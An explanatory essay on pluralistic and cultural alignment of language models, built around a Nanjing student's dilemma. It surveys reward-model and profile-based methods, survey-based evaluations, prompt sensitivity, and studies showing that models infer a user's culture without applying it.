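Suppose interviewers ask people in Nanjing what a student who hates their degree should do, and half say finish it, 30 per cent say switch subjects, and 20 per cent say leave university. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims that a developer could have for a model that is asked such a question.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer, so the student would read the case for finishing, for switching and for leaving. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Somebody still has to decide where the range ends, and if developers make the range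 too wide, the model will give weak views the same standing as strong ones.

A steerable model faithfully adopts a requested perspective. For example, if a student asks what a traditional uncle would say, the model should give a reply that such an uncle could give. Developers have to choose which perspectives to allow, and a broad one such as "Chinese" invites stereotypes.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Across many conversations, the model would recommend finishing the degree half the time, switching 30 per cent of the time and leaving 20 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure how close a model comes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

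| Answer | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the degree | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Switch subject | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Leave university | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and the distance is half that, 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the shares to match.

The distance between a model's overall answers and people's can be zero even when the model is badly wrong about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. Suppose the groups are parents and students, and 80 per cent of parents but only 20 per cent of students say the degree should be finished. If a model swaps the two groups' answers, its overall answers will still split 50 to 50, as people's do, but the distance within each group will be 0.60.

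Distributional pluralism makes most sense for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before paying for interviews. A student who asked a distributional model for advice would get one view drawn at random from that population. A steerable model is more useful to a student who knows whose view they want, and an Overton reply, which sets out the range of reasonable views, is more useful to one who doesn't.

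The Overton aim has had the least testing. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated a clear aim and compared the model with evidence from real people. Only four concerned the Overton aim, and none examined a particular country or demographic group. Developers therefore have little evidence on whether a model can present the range of views that people in Nanjing would consider reasonable.

### Reward models for different groups

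One family of methods changes the reward model. A single reward model treats disagreement among annotators as if they all had little preference either way, so developers can train a separate model for each group and use the one that fits the user. This requires them to know each annotator's group, collect enough judgments from every group, and assume that people in the same group want similar replies.

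Software can look for groups without being told what they are if it knows which judgments came from the same person. Take the earlier example, in which 60 per cent of annotators choose the frank reply nine times in ten and the other 40 per cent choose it one time in ten. If each annotator makes two comparisons, 82 per cent will choose the same sort of reply both times (0.9² + 0.1²). If everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the frank reply 58 per cent of the time, only 51 per cent would choose the same sort both times (0.58² + 0.42²). One judgment per person can't distinguish the two cases, because the frank reply is chosen 58 per cent of the time overall in both. But the groups the software finds may not be cultures. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to any community or stable value, and it might just collect the people who like short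 replies.

Developers who can serve only one reply to everyone could train for the worst-off group instead of the average. This is the idea behind MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose the two groups' reward models give these scores:

| Reply | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be frank with the parents | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
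| Speak to an uncle first | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 5 |

Training for the average favours frankness, while training for the worst-off group favours the uncle. But the second result depends on comparing scores between groups. Adding 10 to both of the minority's scores would not change the gap between them or any prediction about the minority's choices. The lowest score from any group would then be 10 for frankness and 5 for the uncle, so frankness would win. Developers therefore have to find some other way to put the groups' scores on a common scale. They also have to decide how small a group can be and still count, because under this rule the worst-off group determines the result whatever its size.

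*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without group labels. It builds on direct preference optimisation, a common method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself. This method uses the same kind of choice formula as a reward model, but with *β*Δ in place of the gap between the rewards. Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the other, and *β* sets how sharply people distinguish between the two. The standard method uses one value of *β* for every comparison. *MixDPO* uses a range of values and estimates the range's average and spread during training, so that weak and strong preferences can have different effects.

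They tested the method on three preference datasets, including PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. With a small 2.8-billion-parameter model, they report an 11.2-point gain in overall alignment performance. On PRISM, they also measured how much more probable the trained model made the replies people had preferred. The method increased this margin when every demographic subgroup counted equally and left it about the same when every comparison counted equally. This suggests that small groups gained without much loss to large ones.

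However, *β* is always positive in their method, so the formula can describe people who prefer the frank reply strongly or weakly, but not people who prefer the reply involving the uncle. The method treats annotators who choose that reply as if they weakly preferred frankness and happened to pick the other option. It may therefore help groups who feel strongly about something most people accept, but do little for groups that disagree with the majority.

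These methods partly address the claim that some of culture is unconscious, because annotators can recognise a suitable reply without explaining why it is suitable. Annotators also judge whole replies, which preserves some of the connections between parts of a culture, but only those that appear in a single exchange. The methods mostly don't address the claim that culture belongs to groups. A reward model for people in Nanjing would record what they personally like, but not what they expect of each other, unless annotators answered a separate question about it.

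### Answering from a profile

Another family of methods involves giving the model a description of a person or group and asking for the answer that fits. The description can be as simple as the name of a country, and developers may or may not train the model to use it.

DVMap trains the model. Zhu and colleagues built 56,152 examples from World Values Survey respondents in ten countries, each combining a demographic profile with that person's answer to one of 16 questions. The training works as follows:

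1. The model reads the profile and the question, and writes out which attributes matter and how well each option fits them.
2. It does this several times, and may reach different answers.
3. Software gives credit only to attempts that match the respondent's real answer, and adjusts the model to make the more successful attempts more likely.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the result with a non-religious, highly educated Chinese woman's answer to the question about making one's parents proud. The untrained model inferred that she would reject her family's expectations. The trained model treated her independence as compatible with honouring her parents, which matched her answer. This is one hand-picked case, but the same kind of mistake could lead a chatbot to give the student bad advice.

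Over the whole test, the trained model barely beat GPT-4o at predicting individuals' answers. It was somewhat better at matching the overall distribution of answers, with a distance of 0.132 compared with GPT-4o's 0.142 (on a different measure from total variation). That is a respectable result for a model with only 8 billion parameters. But the method needs detailed survey records and assumes that people with the same profile think alike, which the evidence on demographic groups gives little reason to expect.

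Demographic Pluralism needs no survey answers and no training. Wu and colleagues designed it for questions that nobody has yet asked in a country:

1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. Software combines them into groups, using public population statistics, and a language model removes implausible combinations.
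3. For each group, a language model writes a typical person and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A language model predicts the answer shares for each perspective. Software averages them within each group, and then across groups.

The third step distinguishes the method from assigning one opinion to each group. To test its value, Wu and colleagues used survey records to reconstruct the real answers of demographic groups, which they could do for 79 per cent of the groups. The average distance from those answers was 0.381 with one perspective per group and 0.267 with several, so the improvement wasn't due only to errors cancelling out at the national level.

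These figures are Jensen–Shannon distances, not total variation distances. The 50/30/20 example would score 0.23 or 0.28, depending on the base of the logarithm. So the method's estimates were, on average, about as wrong as a model that picks "finish the degree" 80 per cent of the time when half of people do. That might be accurate enough for choosing which questions to survey people on, but not for replacing the survey.

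Training on real survey data can work better, though not reliably. Wu and colleagues compared their method, Demographic Pluralism, with one by Cao and colleagues that trains a model on the share of respondents who gave each answer. On questions left out of the training, the Cao method scored 0.217 with Mistral-7B, against 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.539 against 0.270.

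DVMap and Demographic Pluralism would leave most of the critics' objection unanswered. Both measure success against survey answers, so neither can show that it has captured something respondents are unaware of. Both use attributes such as religion and education in combination, which is a small concession to holism, but they predict answers one question at a time. They could match the shares of people who agree that "parents should pay" and that "parents should choose" without capturing whether the same people hold both views. The shares they try to match also usually reflect private opinion, which can differ from the norms that people expect others to follow.

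### When a better fit means fewer answers

Training a model to fit a country's survey answers can make the model's own answers less varied. For *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues trained six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on answers from 20 World Values Survey respondents in each of 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of other respondents, given each person's country, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The researchers scored the answers for alignment and diversity. Alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of the real respondents, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. Diversity is how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries.

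Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 but reduced diversity. The real respondents had a diversity score of 37.9, while the models' scores fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, and in one case to 0.5. People gave an average of 3.6 different answers to each question, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 for the untrained models and 1.1 to 1.7 for the trained ones. In most cases, a trained model gave nearly everyone the same reply, regardless of country.

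The way researchers score alignment makes this easy to miss. In the 50/30/20 example, if the model has no information about which people hold which view, always answering "finish the degree" will match 50 per cent of them, while giving the three answers in the right proportions will match only 38 per cent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that fully met the distributional aim would therefore get the lower score. DVMap gives credit only for exact matches, so it also rewards always giving the most common answer, except where the profile reveals the person's view.

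But the trained models did not always choose the highest-scoring answer. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of people said they trusted them somewhat, 26.9 per cent not very much and 15.4 per cent not at all. Nearly all the trained models chose "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cautious middle position that stays close to most people's answers. Under their scoring rule, however, always answering "somewhat" would have earned about 0.80, compared with about 0.74 for "not very much", if the remaining 4 per cent trusted foreigners completely.

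Training made the models' answers less varied and, for some people, less accurate. Average alignment improved, but in the Qwen models it fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for one Nigerian profile, even though Nigeria was among the training countries.

The study doesn't establish that developers must always give up diversity to gain alignment, because the trained models with better alignment did not have significantly lower diversity. Zhang and colleagues also had answers from just 280 people, and they tested only supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, not training on preference data. On questions where people had no clear majority view, Wu and colleagues' method, which involved no training, matched the shares of less popular answers more closely than the methods they compared it with. For now, developers who train on survey answers should report both alignment and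 diversity scores, along with the score for the worst-served group.

### Community models and public principles

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues, combines several models that each learned from texts associated with a different community, instead of describing a group to one model. To predict opinions, each model assigns a share to each possible answer, and the system averages these shares with equal weight.

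Wu and colleagues reran this method in 2026 to compare it with their own. With Qwen3-14B, the distance between the method's predictions and real survey answers was 0.337, compared with 0.408 when the prompt named only the country. The method didn't help with Mistral-7B, where the distance was 0.329, compared with 0.322 for the country-only prompt. Demographic Pluralism was closer to people's answers with both models.

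Equal averaging also makes the outcome depend on which communities the developer chooses to model. If one model represents parents and another represents students, each group has half the influence. Replacing the parents' model with separate models for mothers and fathers would raise parents' share to two-thirds, even if nobody's views had changed. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no choice of weights can represent a community that has no model.

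In principle, this family of methods could answer more of the critics' objection than the others. When people write to each other, they may reveal habits they wouldn't think to mention to an interviewer. Their texts can also show which beliefs go together and what people praise or rebuke. So far, though, researchers have compared the models with survey answers, which can't show whether the models have learned any of this. A community's texts also overrepresent the people who write most. Text from internet forums, for example, would include nothing from a grandmother in Nanjing who settles family quarrels by telephone and doesn't post online.

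Another approach is to ask the public for rules. In Constitutional AI, a training method, developers write down principles and a language model, instead of an annotator, judges replies by them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues drew on public input for the principles in Collective Constitutional AI (2024). This approach needs people willing to propose and assess principles, and a procedure for deciding which to keep. If the procedure is a majority vote, "encourage frankness" could pass with 60 per cent support and produce a model as one-sided as one trained on pooled preferences. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a collective constitution can be valuable but caution against assuming that it preserves disagreement.

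A method can help a group write a shared statement instead of only counting its members' votes. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a language model draft a group statement from members' individual opinions, then revise it after members criticised it. Members also ranked alternative statements, and the researchers used the rankings to train reward models that helped the system write more acceptable ones. The final statement could be one that no member would have written alone. Public deliberation therefore addresses the claim that culture belongs to groups better than the other methods do, although a compromise reached in an experiment isn't a norm that anyone already lives by.

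Written principles are worst at capturing unconscious culture, because people can only propose what they can put into words. They also tend to list values separately, even when people have to weigh them together. "Respect what parents have sacrificed" and "support young people's choices" might both win wide approval, but they conflict in the student's case. Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph partly avoids this problem by attaching values to situations.

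### Appropriate conduct instead of combined values

All these methods assume that a model will behave suitably if it has the right information about people's values or preferences. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that people get along because they share a sense of what is appropriate in each situation, even when they disagree about values. The same person can joke with friends, defer to a grandparent and write politely to a manager while holding the same values.

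Their theory has two main parts, conventions and norms. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A norm is behaviour that people encourage, or whose opposite they discourage, through conventions of approval and disapproval. Conventions can be arbitrary, and some norms, such as how close to stand to somebody during a conversation, are hard to state precisely.

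People in two towns could give identical survey answers about honesty, family and freedom, yet have different customs for how a student's bad news reaches the parents. In one town an uncle tells them, and in the other the student writes them a letter. This difference comes from precedent rather than values, so no method of combining the towns' survey answers would reveal it. Preference data could reveal it, because annotators from the first town know the custom and could prefer a reply that involves the uncle, but only if someone includes that reply among the options.

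Leibo and colleagues describe pluralistic alignment as gathering many people's preferences and combining them into a single choice, mostly to make one AI system represent everybody better. They would rather have many systems. A company would supply a base model with fundamental safeguards, and communities and app developers would adapt copies of it to their own norms. The copies would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and would receive more context, such as who is speaking, in what role and for what purpose. Without that context, they argue, a chatbot can avoid trouble only by being bland.

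Continuous learning matters because norms change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose personal assistants keep a running record of their values and pull them towards it. At each step, the assistant updates its record to

(1 − *λ*) × old record + *λ* × current values

If *λ* is 0.1 and a user's position moves from 0 to 1 and stays there, the record reaches only 0.65 after ten steps. In the simulations, a strong pull that never adapts can hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. The model assumes this pull, so the simulations show what such influence could do but don't measure how much influence real assistants have. The same delay affects a chatbot that learned its norms from interviews in 2018.

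Sorensen and colleagues wrote before this criticism appeared, but their definitions partly answer it. An Overton response presents several answers and leaves the choice to the user. A steerable model can follow a particular community's perspective, which is close to what Leibo and colleagues want from an adapted copy. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that users need to be able to customise AI systems within limits. The criticism that everything is combined into a single choice therefore applies much more to a pooled reward model or a majority-approved constitution than to pluralistic alignment as a whole.

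Pluralists can also point out that communities disagree internally. If families in Nanjing had their own copy of the model, somebody would still have to decide whether it learned from the parents' disapproval or the students'. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an extremist network could adapt a model to its own norms, and they see no single rule for when the supplier should intervene. Their theory explains why the student should go to the uncle first better than a value survey does, but it is less helpful when half the family thinks the uncle should stay out of it.

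## Does a model that matches survey answers behave as the culture would expect?

Researchers usually judge a method for adapting a model to a society by how well the model's answers match a survey of that society. But a student in Nanjing who asks a chatbot for advice never sees its survey answers. The match helps the student only if the model gives those answers reliably and its advice follows from them.

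### Chatbots on the cultural map

In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and plotted the results among 107 countries. The models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, on the self-expression side of the map. When the prompt named a country, the later models' answers moved closer to that country's position for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, but not for the rest.

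In June 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 newer models from American, Chinese and European companies. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one fell in the self-expression half of the survey's cultural map. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash lay beyond Sweden. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that the popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

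A position "beyond Sweden" is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's position is an average of people who disagree. If half of Swedes rated the justifiability of abortion at 10 and half at 8, the average would be 9, and half of them would be "beyond Sweden". A chatbot that answers 10 is extreme compared with country averages but not with individual Swedes. Its answer is still far from those of most people in Pakistan.

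Tests that don't use a questionnaire can give a different impression. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote more than 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and other texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. This is compatible with The Economist's result, since the middle of Swedish politics is far from the middle of the world. But a model can also be in the middle because it writes balanced texts, as GPT mostly did, whatever it would choose on a questionnaire.

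Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it matches Chinese survey answers, and it still gives the student bad advice. The survey may have described people in China inaccurately, for instance because respondents judged themselves against their neighbours. The model's answers may be unreliable, so that a slightly different prompt would have changed its score. Or the model may answer the survey accurately every time but not use that information when a student asks for help. Better survey questions would fix only the first problem. A developer has to repeat the test to find unreliable answers, and examine the advice itself to find out whether the survey answers predict it.

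### Small changes to the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested three assumptions behind survey-based evaluation: that a model's cultural leaning is stable, that its agreement with a culture on some topics predicts its agreement on others, and that a prompt can steer it towards a chosen culture. They used five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

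In a test of stability, models answered 180 opinion-poll questions with the answer options in reverse order, or replied with an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of listing "very important" last for a difference between two cultures.

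They also gave the models a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that leaned opposite ways on one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. The models judged 600 pairs, and the researchers varied the format in four ways:

- The model compared the two letters directly or rated each one separately.
- The rating scale had four, five or six points.
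- The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- The model gave its reasons before the rating or gave only the rating.

The effects varied by cultural dimension. For individualism, the assigned role mattered, but comparing the letters rather than rating them separately made no significant difference. Asking for reasons first had almost no effect on power distance (0.015) but a very large effect on long-term orientation (0.770).

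Some of these shifts may not be faults. People also judge things differently when comparing them than when seeing each alone, and a career coach might reasonably want something different from a letter than a hiring manager does. The rewriting could also have made one letter in a pair better written as well as more collectivist. Still, if a study used only one format and found that a model "prefers collectivists", that result would partly reflect the format.

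To test the assumption that a match on one topic predicts a match on others, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the result was close to chance. This was true of both the models' answers and the human scores, so it is not a defect of the models. A country's individualism is a poor predictor of how its people handle uncertainty, so a developer whose model matches China on one has no reason to expect it to match on the other.

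Steering, or telling a model in the prompt to answer as people from a given country, appeared to fail badly. The steered models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Software that searched for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a culture's opinions than a steered model. The comparison may exaggerate the failure, though. The human figures were probably national averages, since they differed so little between countries, and one real person's answers would also be much further from the national average than another country's average is.

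The last experiment examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Asked to use a four-point scale with no neutral option to choose between saving lives in two countries, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. Given a neutral option as well, it chose neutral every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no leaning, since its developers may have trained it to answer such questions politely. A leaning too weak to show when the model can call a tie could still matter when it must choose between two equal candidates for one job interview. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* still ranks people, companies and countries by making newer models choose between two at a time. Its rankings may predict such forced decisions, but they can't show whether a model would have preferred not to choose.

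### Noise compared with what?

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on this instability. They asked twelve models the ten questions behind the cultural map. To measure random variation, they gave each model the same prompt ten times. To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 versions of the prompt in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*_seed + *σ*_prompt) / *σ*_culture

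Here *σ*_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across the ten repeats, and *σ*_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds what Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could score, or 42 per cent. Adding the two standard deviations makes the ratio somewhat higher than the usual method of combining independent errors would.

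*σ*_culture is the spread between the twelve models' average answers, so despite its name it contains no information about societies. Suppose a model's answers on abortion have a standard deviation of 0.4 across repeats and 0.8 across wordings. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the summed noise to *σ*_culture is 1.2 and the model fails. But the model would pass if the same noise were divided by the standard deviation of countries' averages and that were 1.5, because the ratio would then be 0.8. And if every model answered as Swedes do, the spread between models would be tiny and most would fail, even though their answers would clearly differ from Pakistanis' answers.

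The ratio therefore shows whether a test can distinguish one model from another. To find out whether it can identify which society a model resembles, we would have to compare the noise with the differences between societies. Nguyen and Ahmad provide some evidence of this kind. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, which they describe as comparable to distances between countries, but Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

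All ten models that could be placed on the map were in the self-expression half when the prompt was neutral, as in The Economist's test. That general finding is much more reliable than any claim about which models are close together. Tunguz (2026), an investor writing about The Economist's map, calls GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 near-twins, and DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash strangers. Since shifts can be as large as Mistral-7B's, a friendlier prompt might move GPT-4o and R1 apart.

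Some models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. These questions help separate societies on the map, though refusing them may be sensible for an assistant. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so their results don't show how AceGPT would have answered in Arabic.

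Consistent answers don't necessarily reflect a culture either. Qwen2.5-3B was among the most consistent models, but it scored so high on the secular axis that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark it at the edge of their map. They acknowledge that their ratio tests only reliability. A model could pass on every question and still give answers unrelated to the values the survey was designed to measure.

### Telling the model about the country

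Chatbot users sometimes mention where they live, and a developer might hope that this is enough for the model to reflect their culture. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured the distance between each answer and those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (as far away as possible). With English questions and no country named, the models' average distances ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each type of prompt reduced this distance; negative numbers mean the match got worse.

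| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language usually made the match slightly worse. Similarly, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the differences between countries.

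GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen matched people's answers best when the prompt asked them to predict how someone else would answer. For GPT-5.4, this prompt closed about a fifth of the gap between its answers and people's. The remaining gap overstates how much information the model lacks about people's views, because each model gave only one answer per question, and one answer can't match the spread of answers in a divided country. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three unordered options, even choosing the most common answer leaves a gap of 0.50.

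The models did best on religion and on countries that differ visibly from the English-speaking ones, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents reported. A low score on this topic could mean that the model is wrong, but Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told an interviewer. In that case, their answers would overstate their trust, and a model that estimated it correctly could score poorly.

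Across the 13 countries, telling GPT-5.4 "I am from …" changed its answers by 0.166 on average but brought them hardly any closer to the answers of people in that country. The same model came closer when asked to predict what those people would say. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because a user who mentions a country hasn't asked the chatbot to adopt its opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how a model ought to respond. But the student needs the chatbot to use what it can predict about other people in Nanjing, and a good score on the prediction prompt doesn't show that it will.

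### Knowing the country without using it

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use such knowledge in conversation. They chose units of measurement and currency because these are standard within a country and most people would welcome answers that use their own. For example, a user might mention buying something from the French retailer Fnac, or give a phone number in the French format, and then ask for the temperature in a picture. The model should tell that user 40 °C and an American 104 °F.

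With one clue, the best model from each of several families named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and with two it was almost always right. But the models still often answered in the wrong units. They did much better when the prompt told them to work out the user's background first and answer accordingly. This nearly closed the gap for the largest models, but smaller ones still struggled.

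This is the clearest evidence that a model can have the right information and not use it. A survey-style test that asked which units people use in France would have missed the problem. The fault also seems easy to fix once developers know what to look for. Even human annotators playing the chatbot chose the right units only a little over 85 per cent of the time.

The same repair would be riskier for family advice. If a chatbot inferred from a shop's name that the student lived in Nanjing, and then applied its associations with Chinese families, it could easily lecture the student about filial duty. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting replies to a user's presumed culture can perpetuate stereotypes and ignore people who belong to two cultures.

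They also tested vaguer expressions, asking for example whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". Hinting at the country or naming it changed three large models' answers in only about 3 to 9 per cent of cases on average. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether those changes were improvements.

### Fourteen novels and their morals

Interpreting a story is closer to giving advice, because a reader has to decide what matters in somebody else's situation. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) used software to translate plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into 14 languages each. For each story in each language, three people wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Their example of how morals can differ is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, from which one reader might conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should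 share.

Seven models also wrote morals, each prompted to respond as a native speaker from the relevant country. GPT-4o and Gemini produced morals close in meaning to people's, and human judges preferred them. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

A developer who looked only at the judges' preferences would conclude that the models had done better than people. But if each judge prefers a sensible, widely acceptable moral, a system trained on those preferences would offer nearly the same moral everywhere. It is less clear whether this would lose much *cultural* variety. Morals from people who read a story in different languages scored 0.42 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and morals from people who read it in the same language scored only 0.011 higher. Most of the variety among the human readers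 was between individuals, so the models may mostly have lacked this individual variety.

Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work. This could have exaggerated the contrast between human and model morals, but putting the discarded ones back did not change the results. Machine translation might also have made the stories less clear, although people agreed with each other about as much when they read a translation as when they read an original summary.

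### Which values matter for this system?

Bravansky and colleagues argue that one set of national values should not govern every AI system. People may want different things from a medical system, a military system and a writing chatbot, and what they want can vary between groups in ways that a general values survey doesn't predict. They propose asking people which values matter for a particular system, and letting users influence how the system applies those values through their interactions with it.

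Their own experiment comes closest to comparing a model's survey answers with its conduct. They put 72 two-option survey questions to GPT-4o, asking it to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. It chose an option directly, reasoned before choosing, or wrote something longer, such as an editorial or a reply to a radio host. They scored how similar the positions it took were to people's answers, with higher numbers for a closer match:

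| Country | Direct choice | Reasoning first | Longer text | Longer texts with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Bravansky and colleagues see significant variation here, but the differences in similarity are modest and many margins of error overlap. The last column shows a larger change. GPT-4o almost always picked a side when it had to choose an option directly, but often took no clear side when it wrote at length. The similarity scores leave out texts with no clear position, so they don't reflect this change. Similar average scores could also come from different answers to individual questions.

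The experiment is therefore weak support for the proposal, but the argument for the proposal doesn't depend on the experiment. A developer building an advice chatbot for students could ask families in Nanjing what they would want it to do. Parents who think a child should finish a degree might still want the chatbot to explain how to switch to a different one, or they might want it to stay out of the matter and send the student to an uncle. The developer couldn't tell which they wanted from their survey answers about obedience or the importance of family.
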